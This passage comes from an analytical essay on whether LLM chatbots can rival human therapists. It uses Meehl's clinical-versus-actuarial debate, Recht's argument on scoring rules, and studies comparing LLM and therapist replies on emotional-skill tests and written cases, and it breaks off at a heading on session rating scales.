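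But consistent results within a sample can't show that the sample covers everything. The 136 tasks weren't drawn at random from all judgement tasks. If they had been, clinicians' 8 clear wins would imply, by the usual statistical standard, that they clearly win between about 3% and 11% of all tasks. But if half of all tasks are of a kind that researchers never study, clinicians' true share of wins could be anywhere from about 3%, if they never win an unstudied task, to about 53%, if they always do, and a thousand more studies of the usual kind would barely narrow that range.

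There is also reason to expect unstudied tasks to differ from studied ones. To compare an expert with a formula, researchers need an outcome they can record fairly soon, facts a clerk can code, and preferably many past cases. These features also make it easy to build a good formula, so the choice of tasks can favour formulas even when no researcher intends it to.

Dawes concedes that the outcomes in these studies are "short-term and unprofound" and says that most of the research would otherwise have been infeasible. He sees no reason why more important, long-range outcomes should favour clinicians. The distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so clinicians would catch up only if formulas lost accuracy faster than clinicians did. That is a reasonable answer about long-range forecasts, but it doesn't apply to tasks that aren't forecasts, such as replying to a client who has just said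 that she can't see the point of coming back.

Dawes's challenge to produce a counterexample is similarly limited. Researchers have repeatedly looked for clinicians who are better at predicting reoffending, so decades without a counterexample are strong evidence against clinicians who claim to be, but they tell us very little about tasks where nobody could have run the comparison. Bishop and Trout's rule is therefore a sensible default for social predictions, but it gives no independent reason to expect a machine to be better at conducting therapy.

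### Sampling situations as well as people

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already argued that researchers must sample situations, just as they sample people, from the ones to which they want their conclusions to apply. Psychologists tested many people because they knew they couldn't generalize from one, but they would put all of those people in a single situation and generalize to life at large. Brunswik called his alternative representative design and set it out most fully in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956).

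Brunswik's best-known demonstration tested how well people judge the size of objects. He studied one student in her daily life rather than many volunteers looking at a few shapes in a laboratory. Someone followed her, stopped her at irregular intervals and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates were very close to the measured sizes. Although one student poorly represents people in general, Brunswik had a good sample of the situations in which she used her eyes.

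Meehl's psychosis study had the opposite strengths. Its 29 judges and 861 patients produced nearly 25,000 ratings, all from one task. That is plenty of data for a conclusion about telling psychosis from neurosis with this questionnaire, but a sample of only one task for a conclusion about clinical judgement in general.

A clinic choosing between its staff and a formula can follow Brunswik's advice quite cheaply by testing both on its own patients as they come in. Grove and Meehl recommend something similar for clinicians who doubt that a published formula suits their patients. They would have a trainee or a supervised clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

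Representative sampling has a serious weakness for studying emotional support, because it can miss people at risk of suicide. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a random sample of 500 weekly ChatGPT users would on average contain fewer than one person showing signs of suicidal planning. To learn how a chatbot responds to such people, researchers have to collect many more of these conversations than a random sample would include, report the results separately, and weight them by their actual frequency in any overall average.

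### Questions for a contest between AI and therapists

Readers can put five questions to any contest of this kind, including those in which the machine is an LLM.

- Who were the humans? Trainees, volunteers recruited online and specialists in the client's problem are very different opponents. It also helps to know how the scores of individual therapists were spread, because an average can hide several who beat the machine.
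- What could each side see and do? In the old studies the clinician usually had extra information, which made a win for the formula more impressive. A vignette, a short written case to which the therapist must respond, has the opposite effect. It takes away the client's voice and face and the chance to ask another question, all of which a therapist would normally use, while a text chatbot loses much less.
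- Who chose the tasks, and from what? Fifty cases written by the chatbot's developers are weaker evidence than fifty drawn at random from a clinic's records, even if the developers wrote theirs in good faith.
- Who did the scoring? In the electroshock study, a meeting of the hospital's therapy staff judged who had recovered, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score. A chatbot could gain a similar advantage if the raters share its taste for long, warm replies.
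- What did they score against? The criterion might be raters' opinion of a reply, a diagnosis or a client's symptoms six months later.

Choosing the criterion also means deciding what matters, which expertise alone can't settle. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups opposed them. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, who argued about each bullet as a whole. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, then had the experts rate each bullet on only those points. The policymakers wanted to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders, but couldn't agree on which mattered most, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely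 to injure people, and the city adopted it. Similarly, psychologists may accurately rate the warmth of a chatbot's replies, but somebody still has to decide how much a comforting reply tonight should count against a client's being less afraid next month.

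## Why statistical rules win, and whether a chatbot is one

A good formula is very hard to beat once people have agreed on a criterion and score every forecast by the same measure. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that statistical rules are more accurate than clinicians "almost by definition" in the contests Meehl set up. If so, formulas won partly because of how researchers posed the question, and their record supports trusting a chatbot only where its work also has an agreed criterion and a common measure.

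### How past rates become the best forecast

Recht, a computer scientist, begins with the restrictions that Meehl's 1954 book places on comparing clinicians with formulas. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a client will drop out or stay. The clinician and the formula get the same facts about each client, in a form a machine can read. Each is judged on its average score over many clients rather than on any single forecast.

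Some psychologists objected to using averages to predict what one person will do. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not have an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection in 1952, saying that if every patient were unique, doctors couldn't learn anything from their earlier patients either. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose a revolver with one round in its six chambers or one with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will play only once.

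Recht's derivation starts from the average score. Suppose there are $N$ clients. For client $i$, the forecast is $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the client drops out and 0 if not. A scoring function $S$, chosen in advance, gives each forecast a penalty, so lower scores are better:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i)$$

The next step is to sort the clients into groups whose recorded data are identical. A method that uses only those data has to give everyone in a group the same forecast. If $n_x$ clients have the data $x$, and a share $q_x$ of them drop out, the average becomes:

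$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p_x,1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p_x,0)\Big]$$

This version includes no individual clients, so the best forecast for a group depends only on the group's dropout rate and the scoring function.

The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, $(p-y)^2$. With this score, the part in brackets simplifies to:

$$(p_x - q_x)^2 + q_x(1-q_x)$$

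The forecaster can't change the second term. The first term is zero when the forecast equals the group's dropout rate and positive otherwise, so the best possible forecast is that rate.

Nobody knows next year's rate, so the clinic has to use the rate among past clients with the same data and hope that the future resembles the past. Such rates can be very informative. In Burgess's parole records, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts in their files reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. A parole board could reasonably have forecast a 1% or 2% risk for the next man in the top group and about 76% for the next in the bottom group.

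### An overconfident clinician with useful hunches

Suppose 100 clients give identical answers on a clinic's intake form, and 30 of them later drop out. A formula that gives everyone a 0.3 chance of dropping out has a squared error of 0.49 for each client who leaves and 0.09 for each who stays, which averages 0.21. A clinician tries to do better by picking out the clients who will leave, giving 20 of them a forecast of 0.9 and the other 80 a forecast of 0.1.

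| Clinician's forecast | Clients | Dropped out | Clinician's score | Score for forecasting 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| All clients | 100 | 30 | 0.282 | 0.21 |

She does worse than the formula in both groups because she is far too confident. But 40% of the clients she flagged dropped out, compared with 27.5% of the rest, so her flags seem to be somewhat informative. If the clinic kept her flags but replaced her estimates with 0.4 and 0.275, the score would be 0.2075, slightly better than the formula's. With only 20 flagged clients, that improvement could easily be luck, and the clinic would need several hundred clients to find out.

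If the clinician had seen only the form, her different forecasts for identical clients could only have been noise. Any real information in her flags must have come from somewhere else, perhaps how a client sounded on the phone. Recht's derivation excludes this possibility because it assumes that both sides have the same data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a method for using such information. They find groups of cases that a class of algorithms cannot usefully tell apart, then check whether an expert's opinions are related to the outcomes within each group. The method uses past cases to decide how much weight to give the expert in groups where they are related, and ignores the expert in the rest.

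Alur and colleagues also prove a minimum for the gain. When the cases in a group have identical data, the squared error falls by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes. Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together. For the invented clinician, the minimum improvement is about 0.001, and the actual improvement is 0.0025. The researchers also tested the method on detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The physicians did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance.

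The clinician can even beat the form if the clinic scores errors differently. Suppose the clinic wants to phone clients who are about to leave, and it gives two penalty points for a missed dropout and one for an unnecessary call. Phoning nobody misses 30 dropouts, for 60 points. Phoning everybody makes 70 unnecessary calls, for 70 points. Phoning only the 20 clients the clinician flagged makes 12 unnecessary calls and misses 22 dropouts, for 56 points, which is better than either policy the clinic could base on the form alone. But if a missed dropout gets three points, the totals become 90, 70 and 78, and the clinic should phone everybody.

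### Whether the contest was rigged

Recht calls this dependence on the score "metrical determinism", meaning that once people have chosen the metric, the best action follows mechanically. He calls Meehl's game rigged because the organizers turned the problem into one a machine could solve and then measured success with statistics.

This doesn't undercut Meehl's finding, because the scoring still allowed clinicians to do well. The clinician in the example could have forecast 0.3 for everyone. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that a clinic's formula is close to the best one. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. A clinic with records of 2,000 past clients would have about two per group, far too few to calculate a rate. It would need a shortcut, such as adding up points, and an experienced clinician might in principle beat that shortcut.

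Recht's derivation also gives no reason to expect a formula to win when the clinician has extra facts, because a forecaster can use those facts to divide people into finer groups with more accurate rates. Yet in the studies that Grove's team pooled, clinicians usually had extra facts and rarely won. This is an empirical finding about how people combine information, and it could not have been derived mathematically.

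Grove and Meehl's explanation for this failure also accounts for forecasts as extreme as 0.9 and 0.1. A clinician who predicts from a theory of the client needs a well-supported theory, the relevant facts and accurate measurements of them. Grove and Meehl say that no social science can supply any of these. The clinician also has to guess at future events, such as a lost job or a new relationship. A past dropout rate already reflects such events, because some earlier clients lost their jobs too.

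Recht makes a stronger argument about what a score leaves out. He writes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no actuarial evaluation counts, and he worries about removing their discretion. A therapist might spend an hour helping a grieving man who was never going to return, and the dropout record would show only a failure. The clinic should therefore record more than dropouts and admit that some of what it values can't be recorded. But helping him doesn't show that the therapist can predict dropouts better than the formula.

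Metrical determinism therefore limits the scope of Meehl's finding without overturning it. Meehl had anticipated the clinician who claims to sense that a particular case is different. He proposed counting how often such claims turn out to be right, so that "always the actuary will have the final word." This answer is hard to dispute when the claim is a forecast, but it is weaker when a clinician says that the clinic is counting the wrong thing.

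### What Meehl left to clinicians

Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians, and according to Recht he said so in his 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Grove and Meehl cite the 1957 article in suggesting that clinicians should need very clear grounds for overruling a formula when one exists.

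Whether a client will drop out is a question with two possible answers, but there is no limit to what a therapist could say to her next. Even if the therapist had only four kinds of reply to choose from, ten turns of conversation would allow more than a million sequences. No clinic has enough past clients to work out a success rate for each, and whether a reply helps also depends on its wording and on what the client has just said.

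Still, Meehl thought rules could do more than answer yes-or-no questions. In his 1956 article *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, he questioned the usual way of describing a patient's personality from test scores, in which psychologists let "that rusty digital computer in our heads" work until a paragraph emerged. He wanted a cookbook of rules for turning a pattern of scores directly into a description. This is possible because a description is made up of separate statements, such as "the patient is suspicious of others", and researchers can check how often each is true of people with those scores. By 1996 a commercial service was producing automated interpretations of the MMPI, the personality questionnaire in Meehl's psychosis study, for about $30 a case.

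Researchers can't check a therapist's reply this way. "That sounds exhausting" may describe the client's week accurately, but its value depends on how it affects her, which may not be clear for months.

Rules also go out of date. Recht points out that medical risk scores lose their effectiveness within years but can stay in use unchanged for decades. Grove and Meehl argue that a clinician's experience also goes out of date as the world changes, and they recommend rechecking a formula every few years.

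### Whether an LLM counts as actuarial

In their 1989 *Science* article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl said that a truly actuarial method must be automatic and based on empirically established relations. Using a computer isn't enough, because computers can automate clinical judgement too. A programmer could make a computer print "dependency traits" whenever a certain answer appeared on a test, only because a psychologist would say the same.

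Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. Operators can remove most of this variation, which brings the system close to a mechanical rule. But people with the same problem describe it in different words, and the wording can change the answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes that LLMs have moderate validity in tasks such as mental health screening but are not reliable enough for clinical decisions, partly because their results vary with the prompt and over time.

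Such variation matters because inconsistency was one of the clinicians' weaknesses compared with formulas. For a forecast, asking the LLM the same question twenty times and averaging the answers is a simple remedy. That doesn't work for a chatbot talking to a frightened client, because it has to send a single reply and can't average twenty.

The requirement that conclusions rest on measured relations with outcomes is harder for LLMs to meet, though in one sense they meet it very well. Like the Brier score, the score developers usually use to train a model to predict the next word is best when the forecast matches the true rate, so Recht's result applies directly. The best forecast for any passage is the rate at which each possible word follows it. Recht regards today's AI as the latest name for statistical prediction.

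The outcome in that training, however, is what somebody wrote next. The training data contain no systematic record of whether clients got better after reading the words. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of its replies, so approval becomes a second outcome. An LLM is thus an actuarial method for predicting text and, to some extent, approval, but nobody has derived its replies from therapy outcomes. A chatbot that imitates what clinicians write arguably belongs with the clinicians rather than the statistical rules in the old comparison. The 136 studies therefore provide almost no support for trusting it as a therapist.

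A model that learns from experts' judgments instead of outcomes can copy the experts' mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, J. Scott Armstrong's review of methods that infer experts' rules from their forecasts, describes a study in which Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another. Hughes then built a model of a typical expert, which matched the experts' ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The experts had given too much weight to the length of the ear, and so did the model. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts were, so the model may have been no worse than they were. Goldberg's models of psychologists gained a little accuracy from being consistent, but consistency can't correct a rule that gives weight to the wrong things.

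### What outcomes could add

A method can be useful without being derived from outcomes. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes calls a model "improper" if its weights are not chosen to give the best possible fit. Wittman's scale for electroshock patients was improper in this sense, and it still beat the hospital's psychiatrists easily. An LLM could likewise be good at therapy even though nobody trained it on clients' recoveries.

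Improper models earned trust because researchers compared their predictions with what happened. They also depend on someone knowing whether each fact makes the outcome more or less likely. More past convictions mean a higher risk of reoffending for nearly everybody, so a rough weight does little harm. The effect of reassurance is less predictable, since it may help a man who is nervous about a job interview and make things worse for a woman who asks every night whether her headache is a tumour. If a chatbot's training favours reassurance because people like it, the weight will be in the wrong direction for her, and applying it consistently will not correct that.

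An LLM that makes forecasts is easier to test. A clinic could give one its intake notes, ask for each client's probability of dropping out and calculate the Brier score. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose measuring an LLM's predictive knowledge by its equivalent sample size, the number of past cases an ordinary machine learning model would need to predict as accurately as the LLM. If that number were 300 for dropout, a clinic with no records would gain a lot from the LLM, while a clinic with 2,000 closed cases would do better to build its own model. When Gao and colleagues applied the measure to a long-running survey of American households, they found that LLMs had considerable predictive knowledge of some economic variables and much less of others, so a model that forecasts one outcome well may not forecast another well.

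An LLM can also prepare the data for a formula. Recht notes that LLMs can now process detailed health records, so much more information is now machine-readable. A clinic could have an LLM rate each intake interview for hopelessness or hostility, then combine the ratings with a tested formula. The combination would be actuarial even though the LLM isn't, as it was when skilled readers supplied the ratings from social workers' notes.

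To build an actuarial therapist, a developer would have to link its replies to what later happened to clients, and past records are a poor guide to that link. Therapists give a crisis line's number mostly to clients they are worried about, and those clients probably do worse on average than others. A system that learned from old transcripts which replies preceded good outcomes might therefore learn not to mention crisis lines. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), endorses a similar criticism of risk scores in criminal sentencing. Predicting whether someone will reoffend under current conditions is very different from predicting how the length of a sentence would change the risk. Alur and colleagues likewise restrict their work to problems in which the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, such as reading an X-ray or forecasting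 the weather, whereas a therapist's reply is meant to affect it.

Developers could get around this by randomly varying the chatbot's responses, within limits that clinicians consider safe, and following clients for months. They would learn slowly, since each client provides only one final result after hundreds of messages, and they couldn't tell from it which message helped. But a health service can ask the much simpler question of whether more clients recover when it offers them the chatbot or something else. That question has few possible answers and a countable outcome, so it fits Meehl's conditions even though the conversations don't.

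The answer would apply only to the version the service tested. A published formula stays the same until someone revises it, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Clients' results from before the change are then evidence about a system no longer in use.

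## Written tests on which AI outscored therapists

LLMs have matched or beaten people on most of the written tests of emotional skill given to both. Reports of these wins often call the people professionals or experts, but many were students, volunteers or members of the public. In the two studies below that used practising therapists, the LLM's lead was small, and in one it was almost entirely limited to empathy.

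### Tests with an answer key

Some of the earliest claims came from tests that no therapist took. In *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 20 short scenes and asked how each of two characters would feel. Answers earn few points for naming a bodily sensation, more for a single emotion, and the most for mixed emotions that differ between the characters. ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 in January 2023 and 98 a month later. In an earlier study of 750 French people, men had averaged 56 and women 59.

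This scoring suits a system that writes thorough answers. In one scene, a driver sees someone standing on the wrong side of a bridge's guardrail. ChatGPT's February answer listed concern, worry, anxiety and fear for the driver, and despair, hopelessness, sadness, isolation and loneliness for the other person. Someone who wrote "I'd be terrified, and they must be desperate" might understand the scene equally well but score lower. Two licensed psychologists did rate ChatGPT's answers almost 9.8 out of 10 for how well they fitted the scenes, so it wasn't listing feelings at random. In a follow-up, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97, so the test is now too easy to distinguish between strong models.

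*Artificial intelligence and social intelligence* (Sufyan, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI systems with 180 male counselling students at a Saudi university, 72 of them undergraduates. The paper calls these students psychologists. On a 64-question test of social judgement, GPT-4 scored 59, while the doctoral students averaged 47 and the undergraduates 39. Microsoft's Bing chatbot scored 48, and Bard scored 40, below about 90% of the doctoral students' scores. The researchers ran each system only once. Most of the questions were true or false, so guessing every answer would earn about 26 points on average.

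Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, ran a more careful comparison. They gave six LLMs five published tests, ten times each. A typical question describes someone who starts a new job where nobody is friendly, and asks which of four actions would be most effective. The LLMs averaged 81% and the humans 56%. The human scores came from the tests' original validation studies, whose participants were mostly students, with some university staff and people paid to do small tasks online. When the researchers gave the same tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62%.

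The full questions for three of the tests are online, so the models could have learned the answers in training. But the LLMs' lead was larger on the other two, at 30 percentage points each, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. Those two tests have a different problem. They ask what the test-taker would think or do, so a person who honestly admits to brooding over an unfair boss loses marks. An LLM has no boss, so it can simply choose the answer that looks best. Schlegel and colleagues see consistency as an advantage of LLMs, because mood and tiredness often stop people from acting on what they know.

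Professional examinations test knowledge more directly. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (Zeng, 2025) contains 2,252 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US National Counselor Examination, mostly taken from public websites. One asks how Eysenck's theory of personality would classify a sociable, relaxed woman. GPT-4o answered 94% of the questions correctly and Meta's Llama 3.3 answered 91%. The pass mark for the real examination is about 70%. No counsellors answered Zeng's questions, so the results show that these models can answer questions on the syllabus, but not how they compare with practising counsellors.

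Zeng also concludes that several small models lack the necessary knowledge, because they did little better than chance. That conclusion is shaky because four of them scored exactly 26.20%, and their other statistics match what one would get by choosing the same option number for every question. The low scores may come from how the models gave their answers or how the software read them.

*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) compared eight trainee psychotherapists at Hannover Medical School with six LLMs from 2024 on 20 multiple-choice questions about depression and behavioural activation. Behavioural activation is a treatment that helps depressed people return to rewarding activities. The LLMs averaged 61 points out of 100 and the trainees 52. Wrong choices lost points, so these scores mean that the LLMs judged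 about 80% of the answer options correctly and the trainees about 76%. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Lack of textbook knowledge is therefore no longer the main barrier to using LLMs for emotional support. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies with stronger ones, so the scores would probably be higher now. A health service might still use an exam to rule out a weak model, but it would learn very little from another high mark. A chatbot can pick the right treatment for health anxiety from a list of five and still reassure a frightened client every time she asks about her headache, which can keep the anxiety going.

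### Replies to written cases

Vignettes that require a written reply come closer to a therapist's work, but they have no answer key, so someone has to judge the replies. For *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch, Goodman and colleagues recruited 13 professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with five to more than 20 years' experience. Nine had a background in couple therapy. The researchers wrote 18 vignettes about couples, and each professional had a month to reply to nine, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. The professionals' colleagues then voted for the best human reply to each vignette, while the research team chose the best of several ChatGPT replies.

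A sample of 830 American adults rated the winning replies without knowing who had written them. They scored each reply on five statements, including one that the therapist understood the speaker, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' averaged 26.1. ChatGPT's instructions had defined much the same five qualities in detail. The therapists also knew that raters would judge their replies on such qualities, so the instructions gave ChatGPT an advantage only if the therapists had less guidance about what the qualities meant.

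ChatGPT's average rating was only 1.6 points above the therapists', or about a third of a point on each seven-point statement. Individual ratings in the study's model had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the effect is about half a standard deviation, and about 70% of ChatGPT's ratings would exceed the therapists' average. The paper reports a much larger effect of 1.63 standard deviations, which would normally mean that about 95% did. The smaller effect is still a respectable win over experienced therapists who were trying to beat ChatGPT.

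The raters could barely tell who had written what. They correctly identified 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's. But their guesses were strongly related to their ratings. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, compared with 23.8 for those they attributed to ChatGPT. The raters may have marked replies down when they thought a machine wrote them, or they may have assumed that replies they disliked came from a machine.

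In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) separated these explanations by telling a randomly chosen half of their raters who had written each reply. GPT-4 and five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line responded to ten short accounts of personal experiences, half of them happy. On a five-point scale for compassion, GPT-4 led by 0.83 points when raters didn't know the source and by 0.38 when they did. Knowing the source therefore roughly halved GPT-4's advantage, which matters for any service that tells clients they are talking to an AI.

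The paper calls the volunteers expert empathizers, and their organization trains them extensively, but for telephone calls. Raters found their written replies no more compassionate than those of five ordinary people, whom the researchers had picked from a group of ten for writing compassionately. The volunteers' training may add little compassion, but more plausibly, much of what it adds comes through in their voice and timing on a call. GPT-4's lead shows that it writes more compassionate messages than these volunteers do, which is weak evidence about who would be better on the telephone.

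LLMs had their largest lead in the Hannover study, where the trainees and the six LLMs also responded to ten scenes from therapy, such as a patient crying after failing to complete a difficult task. Two licensed psychotherapists, who did not know which answers came from people, gave the LLMs 4.33 out of 5 for empathy and the trainees 3.14. The LLMs were also better at anticipating what the patient would be thinking and feeling. Before the trainees took a course in the treatment, only these two gaps passed the study's strict test for statistical significance. The empathy gap also passed it after the course.

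In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM on answering patients' messages in internet-delivered CBT, a task that a clinic might really give it. In this treatment, patients work through exercises online and a therapist replies to their messages. Four Danish psychologists who had worked on one such programme wrote replies to invented patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of lasting, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. The LLM was Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that a hospital can run on its own computers so that patients' messages stay private. The researchers used its first draft each time.

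Fifty-four psychologists and doctors rated an LLM's and psychologists' replies to five messages and gave them similar scores. On a five-point scale, the LLM scored 4.00 for overall quality and the psychologists 3.96. The LLM scored slightly lower on helpfulness, at 3.85 to 3.93, and the same on keeping to the treatment programme. Only the LLM's lead in empathy, 4.31 to 4.08, was clearly larger than chance would explain.

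The raters' comments were more mixed. They described the LLM's replies as polished but generic, sometimes too empathetic and not challenging enough, which could encourage patients to keep avoiding what they fear. They found the psychologists' replies less tidy but more personal, with more concrete suggestions. Lamm and colleagues warn that raters with complaints may be more likely to leave comments. Translation may also have put the psychologists at a disadvantage, because they wrote in Danish and the LLM wrote directly in English.

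The table below shows each lead as a share of the range of possible scores. All four figures come from raters who did not know the source of the replies.

| Study | Human writers | Raters | LLM's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hatch and colleagues | 13 professionals, best replies chosen | 830 members of the public | 5% (total score) |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | 5 crisis-line volunteers | 126 members of the public | 21% (compassion) |
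| Napiwotzki and colleagues | 8 trainee psychotherapists | 2 licensed psychotherapists | 30% (empathy) |
| Lamm and colleagues | 4 psychologists | 54 clinicians | 6% (empathy) |

Empathic wording clearly doesn't have to come from a therapist. The LLM outscored every kind of human writer, and it came out ahead with both clinicians and the public as raters. Someone who wants a kind, sensible message late at night can get one from a chatbot. The size of the advantage is much less consistent across studies, probably partly because people wrote under different conditions.

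### Length, polish and time

ChatGPT's replies to the couples were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. A longer reply has more room to acknowledge both partners' feelings, so length may have raised ChatGPT's ratings. Hatch and colleagues looked into this with software that scored the replies for qualities such as empathy. ChatGPT's lead on the software's empathy score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations once they adjusted for length and for the kinds of words used, and the remaining lead could have been chance. But they had only 36 replies, too few to separate the effect of length from that of other differences, and they didn't adjust the human ratings the same way.

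In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 readers' questions from ten advice columns and asked about 400 people to compare the columnist's answer with ChatGPT's. People preferred ChatGPT's answers, which averaged 281 words compared with 142 for the columnists. The researchers then told ChatGPT to match the columnist's length and repeated the survey with new participants. ChatGPT's answers, now averaging 143 words, were still rated higher for empathy, helpfulness and overall quality. Length alone therefore did not explain the preference for ChatGPT, at least over columnists, who also have to entertain other readers.

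Differences in length and purpose can still inflate an AI's lead. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, found that LLMs' replies were generally at least as empathetic as doctors' across eight studies. In the best-known of these, raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic and fewer than 5% of the doctors'. That gap mostly reflects what the doctors were trying to do. Howe and colleagues point out that the doctors wrote 52 words on average in an online forum and were trying to convey medical information rather than to comfort anyone.

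The time limit probably affected the trainees' results in Hannover. They had 90 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions and write 30 answers by hand, which is less than two minutes for each. Napiwotzki and colleagues don't discuss the time limit, but they acknowledge that working on paper may have made the trainees' answers shorter and so affected their ratings. The second round, five weeks later, was also uneven, because the trainees had to remember a five-hour workshop while the LLMs had access to the course materials. Even so, the trainees' score for keeping to the treatment method rose from 2.79 to 3.54, which was above the LLMs' 3.31 without the materials but below their 3.96 with them.

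The Danish psychologists had up to half an hour for each message and took a median of 18 minutes. They wrote replies about as long as the LLM's and nearly tied with it. Having enough time and writing as much may explain why they came closer to the AI than the trainees did, but they were also more experienced and faced a single, modest model, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered.

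It is harder to adjust for how polished a reply is than for how long it is. The clinicians in the Danish study correctly identified 79% of the human replies as human, often because the writing was informal or uneven, but they didn't seem to find the replies less useful for that reason. Members of the public may be more impressed by smooth prose, but none of these studies tested that separately.

Length and speed distort the comparison if a company is claiming that its chatbot understands people better than therapists do. They are fair to count if a clinic only wants to know which messages patients would rather receive, because a chatbot will always have time to write a full reply, unlike a therapist with 40 patients.

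### What a single reply leaves out

*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a conversation than vignette studies, in which the client never replies. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers collected transcripts of 154 sessions from public videos, some of them demonstrations or role-plays. At each of the 3,706 points where the therapist spoke, they had GPT-4o mini write a reply. Automated scoring gave its replies an average of 0.72 out of 1 for how well they fitted the conversation.

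The LLM's replies were much longer than the therapists' and used different words. Where the two differed most, the therapists were more often clarifying a point, asking a direct question or ending the session, while the LLM tended to reflect the client's feelings and keep the conversation going. That habit would earn good marks for empathy on a vignette, but over an hour it could use up time a client might have spent deciding what to do about his drinking. The study did not measure which approach served clients better.

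Even in this test, the LLM didn't have to deal with the consequences of its own replies. Before each new turn, the researchers gave it the real conversation so far, including the therapist's replies. If the LLM had misread the client, the therapist's words replaced its mistake. A chatbot working alone has to notice when a client has become distant and repair the damage itself. The researchers found that the LLM's replies matched the therapists' less well as sessions went on, but the decline was about 0.01 over a session of average length, too small to matter much.

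Written tests also leave out silence. A therapist can ask a hard question and wait, and what the client says half a minute later may be the most important thing in the session. A vignette always includes a message to answer, and saying nothing would score zero. Vignettes also don't test what happens when a client stops writing to a chatbot and someone has to decide whether she is busy, better or in danger.

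Risk can also build up too slowly for a single message to reveal it. A man might tell a chatbot in March that he is sleeping badly, in April that his brother has taken the dog, and in May that he feels calmer and has been sorting out his papers. A warm reply to any one of these messages could get full marks, but a therapist who remembered all three would ask him about suicide. A test for this would need cases that unfold over weeks, with the warning signs scattered among ordinary complaints.

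A single reply can be dangerous, but a short test will often miss a system that only occasionally gives one. Lamm and colleagues used five messages and did not assess safety. A system that gave a dangerous reply one time in ten would have about a 59% chance of giving none in five messages. In *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* (2026), eight experts rated replies to 70 scenarios and scored safety separately from empathy. A test of that size would almost certainly catch a system that failed one time in ten, but a system that failed one time in a hundred would still have about an even chance of giving no dangerous replies.

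These tests are even further from measuring change over months. The comment that an LLM's reply might encourage avoidance was a clinician's prediction about an invented patient. All four studies of replies in the table used invented cases, so nobody could ask the client whether a message had helped or see what she did the following week. The advice columns had real correspondents, but other people judged the answers. Those judges preferred ChatGPT's replies, but 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second chose a human when asked who should answer a question of their own.

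## Blind ratings of whole therapy sessions

Three studies have rated whole AI-led sessions on the same CBT skill scale, which is a harder test than rating single replies. An AI system clearly beat licensed therapists in one, lost to a therapist in another, and came close to the human average in the third. LLMs with added clinical software can probably now conduct a typed CBT session that clinicians rate at least as highly as a trained therapist's. But the strongest result comes from the company that makes the software, and the studies rated individual sessions rather than courses of treatment.

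### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

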